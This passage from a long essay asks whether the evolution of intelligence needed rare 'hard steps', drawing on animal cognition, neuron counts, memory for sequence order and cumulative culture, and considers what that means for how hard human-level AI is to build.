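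Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once, since earlier origins may have left no trace. Their example is *Paulinella*, a single-celled organism whose ancestor took in photosynthetic bacteria about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestor of plants and long after it. Biologists know of only three such species. If they had lived a billion years ago and died out, nobody would know that this had happened twice. A successful group can also prevent a repeat by using up the available resources or changing the environment. For instance, early life eventually added so much oxygen to the air that it destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

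These are good reasons not to treat uniqueness as proof of difficulty. They don't show that the steps were easy, because a second origin may have left no surviving evidence or may never have happened. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they accept that the difficulty might lie in the planet's history rather than in biology, if most planets never build up enough oxygen.

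Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen explanation. They assumed that vertebrates could not move onto land until oxygen was high enough, and that intelligence could not evolve until they had. This made fast transitions more likely, because both events then happened fairly soon after they became possible. But they still found a more than 60% probability that waiting times are so long that intelligence would have less than a one in 10^12 chance of evolving. They argue that any alternative to rare chance events must explain the timing of every transition, and that a series of separate delays is a more complicated explanation.

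Their test doesn't settle the question, because it uses the same very wide range of possible waiting times as before. The dates no longer suggest that the transitions were slow, and the remaining probability that they were extremely rare comes mainly from allowing for that possibility at the start. It also isn't obvious that separate delays make the explanation more complicated. Geologists have independent evidence that oxygen rose in stages, and Mills and colleagues cite models in which oxygen was bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis began producing it.

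Carter's formula still gives some information if the last steps towards humans needed roughly modern levels of oxygen. The relevant period then began 400 million years ago and will last another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. If one of these steps was hard, between 17% and 29% of successful planets would have completed it as early as Earth did. With two hard steps the share falls to between 3% and 8%, and with three it is at most about 2%. Late oxygen therefore weakens Carter's case that any step was hard, but one very hard step towards intelligence remains possible.

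Telescopes may help decide between the two accounts. If older Earth-like planets commonly have oxygen-rich atmospheres, the steps that lead to them aren't hard. Astronomers would learn less about intelligence this way, unless they also detected signs of technology.

### What engineers can infer

Even if our origin was very improbable, our existence shows that human-level intelligence can fit inside a skull. A child develops it from less than a gigabyte of genetic information. It therefore doesn't require a machine the size of a planet or a program too long to store.

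Many of the steps where evolution may have needed luck are also irrelevant to AI. As Shulman points out, engineers already have computers, so they don't need to reinvent multicellular life. They also don't have to wait for oxygen to build up in the atmosphere. Even if life almost never evolves complex cells, intelligence might be easy to produce once brains exist. So Snyder-Beattie and colleagues could be right that civilisations are extremely rare without this implying that AI is hard to develop.

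The argument from problem difficulty depends on a stronger premise, that workable designs for intelligence are not too hard to find. This premise has very strong support if SIA is correct, but modest support under SSA. The timing makes a long series of hard steps very unlikely, especially among our recent ancestors, but it is compatible with one extremely hard step shortly before humans, or with hidden luck much earlier, such as an ancient nervous system that happened to be unusually easy to extend. Either could be a serious obstacle for engineers.

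Even if intelligence was easy to evolve, it might still be difficult to engineer, because people and evolution are good at different things. Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as relatively hard for evolution but relatively easy for modern civilisation. But a bacterium can build a complete copy of itself from simple chemicals in under an hour, and no engineer has made a machine that comes close. We can't tell from fossils whether intelligence is easier for evolution or for engineers.

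The argument from problem difficulty therefore can't establish by itself that human-level AI is within reach. It gives a moderate reason to doubt that there are many separate obstacles, but it doesn't show how large the biggest one is. Other animals are further evidence about the steps between simple nervous systems and human brains. We would exist whether or not crows and octopuses had become intelligent, so the selection effect doesn't guarantee that we would find intelligence in them.

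## How far did other animals get?

The selection effect doesn't apply to what evolved outside our ancestry, in animals such as octopuses and crows. Suppose only one lineage in a million gets from a worm's nervous system to flexible learning. We would still be certain to find flexible learning in our line, but the chance of finding it in octopuses would be one in a million.

This makes other lineages especially informative for anyone who reasons by SSA. Shulman and Bostrom argue that each case of convergent evolution, where separate lineages evolve the same trait independently, rules out one way intelligence could have been extremely hard to evolve.

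We can learn more about how intelligence evolved from an intelligent animal if its common ancestor with humans had a simple nervous system. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Insects also descend from it. Birds and mammals separated about 320 million years ago, when their common ancestor already had a proper brain. Elephants and humans separated only about 100 million years ago. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror, and a review cited by Shulman and Bostrom rates them as comparable to the non-human great apes. But their common ancestor with humans was already a mammal, so elephants are evidence only about the later steps in the evolution of intelligence.

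### Open-ended learning

Most animals can learn simple associations, for example that a certain smell means food. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study the evolution of consciousness, describe a more powerful form called unlimited associative learning. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* defines it as learning in which the number of possible associations and actions is practically limitless.

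An animal with this ability can learn about combinations as well as single cues. If flowers differ in 20 features, each present or absent, there are more than a million combinations, and the animal could learn that any one of them means nectar. It can also learn in chains, so that a sound becomes attractive because it precedes a light that precedes food. And it can revise the value of something it has already learned about. *Consciousness*, a later account of the theory, compares this to heredity. Genes can vary in so many ways that the number of possible lineages is vast, and unlimited learning similarly allows a vast range of behaviour within one lifetime.

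Ginsburg and Jablonka find this kind of learning in most vertebrates, some arthropods (such as honeybees), and cephalopods, which include octopuses and cuttlefish. They think it first evolved in the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. If they are right, it probably evolved separately at least three times, in descendants of an ancestor that had hardly any brain but may already have had the simpler kind of learning.

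Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka are mainly interested in consciousness. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (2020) uses this kind of learning as a marker of the transition from non-conscious to conscious life. Researchers can test how an animal learns without settling whether it is conscious. "Unlimited" refers to how many different things an animal could learn, not to how difficult they can be, so an animal may have this ability and still be unable to plan.

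Honeybees show that a small brain can also generalise. In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to look at a coloured sample and then choose the same colour in a maze. The bees could then match striped patterns without further training, and bees that had learned the task with smells could do it with colours. They had learned something about sameness that didn't depend on a particular colour or smell.

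Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and Shulman and Bostrom list memory, visual communication and tool use among their abilities. Some carry coconut shell halves across the seabed and later shelter in them. The shells are only a burden while being carried, so the behaviour looks like preparation for the future, but it could be an instinct.

### What scrub jays remember

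The best-known experiment on animal memory used scrub jays, which bury food and return for it later. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published it in 1998, and *Time in mind* describes the design. The jays hid peanuts and wax worms, and could search for them either 4 or 124 hours later. Jays prefer fresh worms to peanuts, but one group had learned that worms go bad. These birds searched mostly for worms after 4 hours, but after 124 hours they avoided the worms and went for the peanuts.

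To test whether the jays had forgotten the worms after five days, the researchers raised another group that only ever found fresh worms. These birds kept searching for worms after both delays. Smell could not have guided either group, because the researchers removed all the hidden food before each test.

The birds therefore seemed to remember what they had hidden, where and when. *Episodic memory in animals?* explains why the "when" matters most. A rat can learn to press the left lever for water and the right one for food without remembering any particular occasion, so knowing what is where doesn't require memory of an event. A jay that switches from worms to peanuts after five days must have some record of how long ago it buried the food.

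Later experiments made simpler explanations less likely. In one, the jays buried worms on one side of a tray and peanuts on the other, 120 hours apart and in either order, so they couldn't rely on how familiar the tray looked. According to *Why might animals remember?*, jays also change their expectations about their buried food when they discover that other food of the same kind has decayed faster or slower than expected. They can also learn the reverse rule, that worms are worth digging up after a long delay but not after a short one. This suggests that jays have a small world model as well as a memory, since they combine a record of the past with a prediction of what they will find if they dig.

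Researchers call this "episodic-like" memory because a jay can't report whether it relives the event. Engineers need a system to keep a usable record of what happened, so whether it also relives the event matters less to them.

It is harder to say whether this memory evolved independently of ours. Jays rely on the hippocampus to remember their food stores, as people do to remember events, and both probably inherited it from their common ancestor. Cuttlefish are better evidence of independent evolution because they have no hippocampus. *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* finds that they too remember what, where and when, and that old cuttlefish do not lose this ability as old people often do. Closeness to humans is also a poor guide to which animals have this skill. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* reports that the chimpanzees found food by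 associating it with locations instead of remembering what, where and when.

### Do ravens plan?

Jays also store food where they will need it the next morning, but they evolved to store food. Critics pointed out that such planning might work only for food. Kabadayi and Osvath therefore tested ravens on tasks for which they have no known instinct (*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, 2017). Ravens rarely use tools, and nobody has seen wild ravens barter.

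Five hand-raised ravens took part, most of them in both tasks. In one, they learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it, and in the other, to trade a token to a person for food. The researchers then took away the box or the person and offered each bird a tray with the useful object and three useless ones. The bird could use its choice only after a delay. In some trials the tray also held a small piece of food that the bird could eat immediately, but only by giving up a better reward later. The percentages below show how often the ravens chose the useful object.

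| Delay before use | Small reward on the tray | Tool | Token | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% | 25% |
| 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% | 25% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% | 20% |
| None | Yes | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Kabadayi and Osvath emphasise that every raven chose the useful object the first time, before it could have learned from earlier trials that waiting would be rewarded. They also emphasise that the ravens gave up the small reward more often when they could use the object at once, so the birds seemed to take the delay into account. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that ravens plan as well as apes do, and that planning evolved separately in the two groups.

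In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) replied that learned associations might explain all of this. His model stores the value of doing a certain thing in a certain situation and, separately, the value of the situation or object itself. An object that leads to food gradually becomes valuable in its own right, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. For example, a trainer's click becomes valuable to a rabbit that has often heard it just before a treat.

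Suppose the good food is worth 6 and the small reward 2, as in Lind's simulations. With each trial, the value of an object or person moves a fifth of the way towards the value of whatever follows it. After one successful exchange, the person who takes tokens is worth 1.2. On the next trial the token leads to that person, so it gains a fifth of 1.2, or 0.24. If we ignore the small penalty the model assigns to each action, the token is worth more than the small reward after 6 exchanges. The ravens had 35 exchanges in training, which brings the token's value to 5.98, almost as much as the food. A bird that has never imagined the future would then choose the token over the small reward on the first trial of the test.

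Lind ran the model on 500 simulated animals, and it reproduced the main pattern of the raven results, including the dip when a small reward was available and the perfect scores when there was no delay. It underestimated how well the ravens did with the tool. It also matched an earlier study of orangutans and bonobos. In the model, the apes did worse because they had less training and no chance to learn beforehand that the other objects were useless. When Lind removed conditioned reinforcement, the model failed, and the simulated animals increasingly took the small reward.

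The simulations show that the ravens could have behaved as they did without planning, but they don't rule planning out. A fairer test would make the best object depend on the task the animal will face later. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, crows watched someone set up a particular apparatus and later had to choose an object to use with it. Three of the four crows changed their choice to suit the apparatus they had seen, so they weren't just picking the object they valued most. They could still have learned to associate the sight of each apparatus with the right object. The sample was also small, since only four of the nine crows that started had passed the training.

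Behaviour that looks inventive can have an ordinary explanation too. Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow, became famous for bending a straight wire into a hook, without training, and using it to pull up a bucket of food. Researchers later found that wild crows of her species also bend some of their tools, so she may have applied a natural habit to a new material. *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues, 2009) describes tests of seven crows on tasks that required up to three tools in a row, using one to get the next. The researchers point out that several mental processes could produce this behaviour.

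Even under Lind's explanation, the ravens have a valuable ability. His model resembles the reinforcement learning that AI researchers use, and it solves a version of the credit assignment problem by passing value back from the food to the earlier steps that led to it. If Lind is right, the experiments are evidence that birds are powerful learners, not that they search through imagined futures.

### Replay in the rat's brain

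Behaviour alone may never settle whether an animal is imagining the future, but researchers can record activity in a rat's hippocampus while the rat might be doing so. Neurons called place cells each fire when the rat is in a particular spot, so a run through a maze activates them one after another. When the rat stops, the cells often fire again in the same order or in reverse. *Is there a pilot in the brain?* reports that this replay lasts about 50 to 100 milliseconds. Because researchers know which spot each cell represents, they can tell which route is being replayed.

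Replay can also represent paths an animal hasn't yet taken. In an experiment described in *Wandering tales*, rats learned which of 36 familiar locations in an open arena held a reward. They could return to it from random starting points by routes they had never taken, and sequences of activity in the hippocampus before they set off predicted where they would go. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, rats could see food along a path they hadn't yet entered. Their place cells fired in sequences representing that path before they entered it, and the rats later preferred it.

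This looks very much like search over a world model. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* finds that replay in rats resembles the way an artificial agent stops and tries out imagined routes before it moves. *What is memory?* reports that a rat's working memory for places gets worse if the bursts of activity in which replay occurs are cut short just before it has to choose. Rats therefore seem to need these bursts to choose well, although that result doesn't show that they use them to compare options.

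However, some replay has little to do with what the rat does next. *The hippocampus as a generative model* describes an experiment in which replay mostly represented places where the rat had found rewards before and places it hadn't visited recently, regardless of what the rat chose next. Such replay may protect old memories from catastrophic forgetting, much as mixing old material into an AI model's training data does. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* presents a model of replay that reproduces the known findings without assuming that replay improves decisions, though the paper allows that other parts of the brain might sometimes use what is replayed.

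The evidence for a world model is stronger than the evidence for search, because a rat that finds a new route to a hidden goal must know how the places connect. *Human hippocampal ripples tune cortical responses based on predicted uncertainty* notes that the bursts accompanying replay have been found in every mammalian brain that researchers have examined, including ours. Rats and people therefore probably inherited both abilities from the same early mammal instead of evolving them separately. Because that mammal was our ancestor, the selection effect applies to any luck involved in evolving them.

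### Did bird and mammal brains converge?

Birds have no neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that mammals use for much of their perception and reasoning, but they process sights and sounds through a comparable circuit. One group of neurons receives signals from the senses, another combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. If birds and mammals inherited this circuit from a common ancestor, clever birds would be little evidence of how easily the circuit evolves.

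Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), compared how sensory circuits form in chicks, geckos and mice. They labelled newly formed neurons in the embryos and tracked where each one ended up. In one of the two main chick circuits, the neurons that receive sensory signals form first, whereas in mice other neurons form before them. The circuits also grow from different regions of the embryonic brain. The neurons that reduce activity are much the same in chicks and mice, but most of the neurons that pass signals on have diverged.

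Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits probably evolved separately and came to work in similar ways. This conclusion depends on their assumption that parts inherited from a common ancestor still develop in similar ways. Other researchers have argued for a shared origin because the adult circuits have similar connections and use some of the same genes. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues studied sensory circuits, so their results don't directly show whether memory or planning evolved twice.

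In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who took part in the study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. Birds and bats evolved flight separately, but their wings both evolved from a front leg that their common ancestor already had, so describing the wings as convergent can leave out what the two groups inherited.

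### Lucky ancestors and dead ends

These clever animals may all have built their intelligence on something much older that they shared. Shulman and Bostrom point out that they all had an ancestor with a nervous system, and that nervous systems seem to have evolved only once. If neurons took extraordinary luck to evolve, octopuses and crows would have inherited the results of that luck just as we did. Some biologists, notably Leonid Moroz, have since argued that comb jellies evolved neurons independently, but this is disputed.

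The lucky ingredient could also be some obscure feature of early nerve cells that made later intelligence possible. Similarly, eyes have evolved many times with very different designs, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, both inherited from a common ancestor. Artificial neural networks give some reason to doubt that engineers would need such a feature, because they can learn to write programs even though their units are far simpler than living neurons.

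An animal may also be clever in a way that can't be extended. Chess programs beat every human player, but nobody could turn one into a scientist through small improvements. Octopuses or crows might have brains that get good results by methods that stop working well before human level. If so, we could learn little about AI from how easily those brains evolved. We can't tell from their behaviour alone, because two very different designs can produce the same behaviour on simple tasks. Open-ended learning and the bees' grasp of sameness suggest designs more general than a chess program's, but a jay's ability to remember how old its food is may depend on specialised machinery.

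### Which capacities evolved more than once?

The case for repeated evolution is much better for some of the five capacities than for others.

| Capacity | Best evidence outside the human line | Did it evolve separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | What, where and when in cuttlefish and jays | Very probably in cuttlefish; jays may have built on a shared hippocampus |
| Learning | Open-ended association in insects, cephalopods and vertebrates | Probably, starting from simpler association |
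| Generalisation | Honeybees that apply "same" to new materials | Probably, but the tests cover a narrow range |
| World-modelling | Jays' expectations about decay; rats' new routes | Possibly in birds; rats and humans inherited much of the same machinery |
| Search | Tool choice in crows and ravens; replay in rats | Not established, since learning or memory may explain the results |

No other lineage has combined these capacities at anything like a human level. Shulman thinks that level may still be fairly easy to reach from a worm's nervous system. But the evidence from other animals doesn't rule out either kind of luck that the timing left open. Evolution may have passed one hard step shortly before humans, or an ancient nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend. He thinks the evidence does rule out a hard step long after the Cambrian on the way to the intelligence of a crow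 or an octopus.

The repeated evolution of memory and learning fits the view that the requirements for self-improvement are few and easily found. But crows and octopuses could also have most of the requirements and be stuck. They may have every capacity but too little of each, in which case a larger brain of the same kind could be enough, or they may lack something that only humans evolved.

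## Did humans gain a bigger brain or a new mechanism?

If crows and octopuses merely have too little of each capacity, engineers could hope to reach human-level intelligence by scaling up methods they already have. But if other animals lack a particular mechanism, making a system bigger might never be enough, and someone would have to invent the missing part. Researchers have proposed explanations of both kinds.

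### Counting neurons

Brain size alone can't explain the difference, because elephants and whales have much bigger brains than people. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the difference depends on the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain. She and a colleague developed a quick way to count them. Researchers grind brain tissue in detergent until it becomes an even suspension of cell nuclei, then count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope. A stain that marks only neurons shows what share of the nuclei came from them.

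The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, around 16 billion of them in the cortex. An African elephant has 257 billion, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cortex is twice as big as ours but has a third as many neurons.

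This is because in most groups of mammals, a cortex with more neurons also has larger neurons, spaced further apart, while in primates the neurons stay tightly packed. According to *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025), the weight of the cortex rises as the number of neurons to the power of 1.09 in primates and 1.58 in other mammals. Ten times as many neurons therefore make a cortex about 12 times as heavy in primates and 38 times as heavy in other mammals. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) concludes that the human brain follows the ordinary primate rules and is remarkable only for its total number of neurons.

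| Species | Brain weight | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.46 kg | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.45 kg | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.42 kg | 5.6 billion |
| Killer whale | 6.05 kg | 4.7 billion (predicted) |
| Minke whale | 2.68 kg | 3.2 billion |
| Short-finned pilot whale | 2.82 kg | 3.0 billion (predicted) |
| Baboon | 0.15 kg | 2.9 billion |

Whales and dolphins are the hardest test for this explanation. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has over 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than any other mammal studied, including humans. If that is right, the number of cortical neurons can't be what sets people apart. But Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues (2014), in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, studied whales'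 closest land relatives, the even-toed hoofed mammals, and the scaling rules they found imply that a pilot whale has only about 3 billion.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested those rules on a minke whale and found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, where an earlier study had estimated 12.8 billion. For a cortex of that weight, the rule for non-primates predicted 3.4 billion and the primate rule predicted 35.9 billion. They think earlier researchers looked at too little tissue. The earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, so each one represented about 60 million.

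The new count comes from half of one whale's brain, and the team includes Herculano-Houzel, whose theory the count supports. The rough agreement between the two minke studies on the number of other cells is weak evidence for the count, because 10 billion mislabelled neurons would be hard to notice among 133 billion other cells. The count's agreement with a rule derived from other species is better evidence. Nobody has yet repeated the pilot whale count with the new method.

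Even without the whales, people have only about 2.5 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, which is a fairly small difference to explain a very large gap in ability. The number also varies widely among people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) summarises three studies in which individuals had between 7.2 and 32 billion. The lowest figure is below the 8 to 9 billion that researchers estimate for gorillas and orangutans, yet that person could presumably talk. Some of this spread must come from differences in method, but it still makes a strict threshold in the number of neurons unlikely.

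### From more capacity to new abilities

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) try to explain how a modest increase could have such large effects. They use "information capacity" to mean how much information a brain can store, and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning, in a given time. They think humans evolved a general increase in this capacity, without a special module for language, tools or social reasoning. They object that researchers who credit a single key ability disagree about which one it is, and that people have to learn most of what sets them apart, such as mathematics.

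Humans learn faster even in tasks that have little to do with language or social life. In one task, an animal sees three wooden objects and gets food for tipping over the odd one out. Monkeys needed 3,508 trials to reach 90% accuracy, chimpanzees 2,208, children aged three to five 203, and six-year-olds 96. In another task, people learned more than 2,500 new pictures in five hours, whereas baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000.

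Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that such differences in degree can produce differences in kind because some patterns don't show up in short sequences. Nobody who has seen only AB or ABA can tell that AB is repeating, but ABAB makes it visible. They demonstrated this with a program that looks for the shortest rule that generates a sequence. For abbabbabb, "write abb three times" is shorter than the sequence in the program's terms and also predicts what comes next. With fewer than four or five items, there was generally no rule shorter than the sequence, so even an ideal learner could only memorise it. Analogies also need four items, as in "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar".

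An animal that can keep only three items in mind would therefore miss a whole class of rules. On a test of tapping locations in the right order, baboons were consistently above chance only with three or four items, while people managed six. In another study, a child and a young bonobo grew up with similar exposure to language. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 to 3.2 meaningful units, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much longer sentences than it could produce, and could tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water. It had trouble with requests to hand over two things at once, which have simple grammar but are harder to remember.

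However, the threshold isn't as clear as the argument suggests. After a year of practice, chimpanzees could recall the locations of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people. If holding five items were enough for complex rules, these chimpanzees should have been able to learn them. Cantlon and Piantadosi can reply that holding locations in mind differs from making information available to the whole brain. But they acknowledge that information capacity is hard to measure directly. Without an independent measure, one could attribute any failure by an ape to insufficient capacity.

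### Recursion

The best-known proposal for a new mechanism came from Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch in a 2002 article, *The Faculty of Language*. They suggested that the only part of language unique to humans might be recursion, applying a rule to its own output. For example, "it is raining" can go inside "Mary thinks that it is raining", which can go inside a longer sentence, and so on without limit. In a later version of the idea, the new mechanism is an operation that joins any two elements into a unit. It joins "ate" and "marshmallows", then joins the result to "Wendy". Some theorists believe this operation arose from a single mutation.

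People can't follow much nesting. Cantlon and Piantadosi give the example "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which is grammatical but almost impossible to understand. The reader has to remember three unfinished clauses until their verbs arrive, and deeper nesting takes more memory. Computer scientists have proved that a machine can't recognise patterns with unlimited nesting if its memory grows too slowly with the length of the input. An animal could have the right rule and still fail because it runs out of memory, so failure doesn't show that it lacks recursion.

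Researchers have tested animals on sequences that work like brackets. The order ( [ ] ) is nested because the inner pair closes before the outer one, while ( [ ) ] is not. In a 2020 study, Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues tested American adults and children, adults from an Indigenous group in the Amazon, and macaque monkeys. All of them learned to put symbols in a nested order and then received new combinations. The human groups tended to nest these too, although the training also fitted a simpler rule. The macaques did so only after extra training. Children with better working memory were more likely to nest. Crows later did at least as well as the macaques on the same task.

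These results make it hard to claim that only humans can produce a nested order, but animals may do so without recursion. An animal best remembers the opening bracket it touched most recently. If it touches that bracket's partner first, it produces a nested order without following any rule about nesting. Tests with only two pairs can't distinguish this shortcut from recursion, and longer tests would strain the memory of people as well as crows.

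### Remembering what came first

*Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) argues instead that only humans faithfully remember the order of arbitrary events. Other animals would then lose information about order before they could reason about it. Much of what people do depends on order. For example, "killer whale" and "whale killer" mean different things, as do 3 − 5 and 5 − 3.

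"Memory for stimulus sequences: a divide between humans and other animals?" collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. In one, pigeons had to tell a sequence of two coloured lights from the other three sequences the same lights can form. They needed 1,000 trials per sequence to reach 85% accuracy. People who did the same task passed 95% within 25 trials.

Ghirlanda and colleagues think animals rely on memory traces. While a light is on, its trace grows towards a maximum of 1, and when the light goes off, the trace fades towards 0. The animal knows how strong each trace is, but not which light came first.

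To see how this causes mistakes, suppose each light lasts one second. In each second, a trace moves halfway to 1 if its light is on and loses three quarters of its strength if its light is off. The table shows the two traces after each sequence and their distance from the red–green traces, treating each pair as coordinates on a map.

| Sequence | Red trace | Green trace | Distance from red–green |
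|---|---|---|---|
| Red–green | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Green–green | 0 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Green–red | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.53 |
| Red–red | 0.75 | 0 | 0.80 |

An animal with such a memory should confuse red–green most often with green–green and least often with red–red. Dogs and pigeons show this pattern. The model's average error across 68 data sets was 5.9%, although Ghirlanda and colleagues adjusted the rates of growth and fading for each experiment, which makes a good fit easier to get. The model also explains how zebra finches responded to unfamiliar sequences. Finches that had learned to respond to ABA but not to BAA also responded strongly to BABA and weakly to BBAA, as if the first sound hardly mattered.

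The proposal allows for specialised memories, such as those birds use to learn songs, and for animals to learn long chains of actions. *Sequences and animal intelligence* (2025) distinguishes these chains from the sequences an animal perceives. An animal can learn each step in a chain from the value of what follows, as in Lind's model of the ravens, without remembering the order of past events.

The 108 experiments included no apes, but *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of four bonobos. The screen showed one of two colours, then either the same colour again or the other one. The bonobos had to press one button for a particular order of the two colours and another button for the other three sequences. After an average of 2,370 trials, they still scored close to chance. Five students learned the task in about 22 trials.

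This is weaker support than it looks, because the bonobos did worse than the trace model predicts. Even fading traces make red–green easy to tell from red–red, and pigeons eventually learned a very similar task. The bonobos may have had trouble with something else, such as linking the colours to the buttons. Kanzi, a bonobo famous for his language training, scored between 61% and 63% on all four sequences, while the other three bonobos scored below 50% on every one. A further experiment that tested directly for memory traces was inconclusive.

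*Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (Reindl and colleagues, 2025) reports that both people and chimpanzees find sequences easier to tell apart when the order makes causal sense. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) replied that these results support their hypothesis. Both sides may be partly right. If causal order helps chimpanzees, tests with meaningless lights underestimate how well chimpanzees handle order in everyday life. But people also remember orders that have no causal logic, such as the sounds in a word.

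Telling themselves "blue, then yellow" may help people do well on these tests, but it can't be the whole explanation, because seven-month-old infants can pick up a pattern such as XYX in a string of syllables and recognise it in new ones. *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task* (2026) reports that the birds had much less success with a similar pattern.

### Genes that enlarge the cortex

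Geneticists have found some of the changes that may have enlarged the human brain. Among living species, only humans have ARHGAP11B, an altered partial copy of an older gene. It appeared roughly five million years ago, after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. In 2015, Marta Florio and colleagues added it to mouse embryos. The embryos produced more of the precursor cells that give rise to neurons, and some grew folds in their normally smooth cortex. Michael Heide and colleagues reported in 2020 that the gene also gave marmoset fetuses a larger and more folded cortex. In 2018, two teams described NOTCH2NL, a group of related human genes that delays when precursor cells turn into neurons. The cells divide more times first, so they can produce more neurons.

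These experiments show that small genetic changes can add neurons, and that such changes occurred in our own line. This makes the capacity explanation more plausible, since adding neurons wouldn't have required a complicated new design. But the marmoset experiment ended before birth, so it provides no evidence about intelligence. Neanderthals also had ARHGAP11B, so it can't explain any difference between them and us.

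Growth genes also don't rule out a new mechanism, because that mechanism might have needed a larger cortex. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that no similar genetic evidence exists for a special language or social-reasoning circuit. However, a gene that slightly changed how neurons connect would be much harder to recognise than one that thickened the cortex, because researchers can see a thicker cortex under a microscope.

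### Which explanation fits better?

Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the same 108 experiments as Ghirlanda and colleagues, but as evidence that humans have more capacity. Two details count against their reading. Telling red–green from green–red requires remembering only two items, so a limit of three or four can't explain why animals find it so hard. Ghirlanda and colleagues also found no clear differences in learning speed between the other species, although those with more capacity should have learned faster. But they had little data for most species, and on tasks that involve learning a general rule from many examples, apes learn faster than Old World monkeys, which do better than lemurs and their relatives.

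Tests that reduce the demands on memory could help show whether humans gained more capacity or a new mechanism. If apes then succeed at human-like reasoning, they were short of capacity rather than missing a mechanism. There is already some evidence for this, since chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can match one relation to another, which apes without such tokens usually fail to do. But if well-motivated apes that clearly understand a task still confuse two-item sequences, greater capacity won't explain the human advantage. A reliable count of more cortical neurons in a dolphin than in a person would rule out only the simplest version of the capacity explanation, since neurons may differ in how much each can do.

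Current evidence moderately favours greater capacity as a large part of the answer. The human brain follows the primate pattern, and animals have had at least some success at most abilities once thought uniquely human. Memory for order is the best candidate for a new mechanism, but it has not yet been convincingly tested in apes. If capacity is the whole answer, there may have been no hard step between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and us.

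That would be encouraging for AI developers, who can add capacity much faster than evolution could. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that general methods with more computing power overtook systems built around expert knowledge in speech recognition, chess and computer vision. But the number of items a system can hold is no longer the main limit. A language model's context window can hold many thousands of words, yet the model may still learn little that lasts from its experience. Enlarging the window further would expand only part of what a human brain does.

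A missing mechanism would be a serious obstacle only if engineers didn't know how to build it. Programmers have used recursion since the 1950s, and any computer file preserves the exact order of its contents. The designers of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, faced a version of the problem with order that animals supposedly have. The transformer's central operation doesn't account for word order by itself, so they added a signal to each word to mark its position. If recursion or memory for order is what separated humans from other apes, AI systems already have the basic mechanism, though a mechanism that nobody has yet identified could still be an obstacle.

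## Did humans get ahead by learning from one another?

Comparing brains leaves out most of what people know. The !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert know how to find water, track game and make arrow poison, while the Inuit know how to live on tundra and ice. In *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, Boyd and Richerson (1996) point out that people live in both places with the same kind of brain, and that no other animal lives in such a wide range of habitats. Nobody could work out all these skills alone, so people learn them from others, who learned them from earlier generations.

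Cumulative culture is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. If it explains most of the gap between what humans and other apes can do, that gap is weak evidence of how much better a single human brain is than another ape's.

### How knowledge builds up

Knowledge accumulates only if copying is accurate enough for an improvement to outlast its inventor. Boyd and Richerson illustrate this with early stone tools. Suppose one hominid discovers how to knock sharp flakes off a rock. Its companions spend time near the same rocks, and some of them learn to make flakes too, each by trial and error. The habit can last for generations. But if a talented individual finds a better way to strike the stone, the improvement is lost when that individual dies, because every learner starts from scratch. Learners who copy what they see can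 start from the improved method and add to it.

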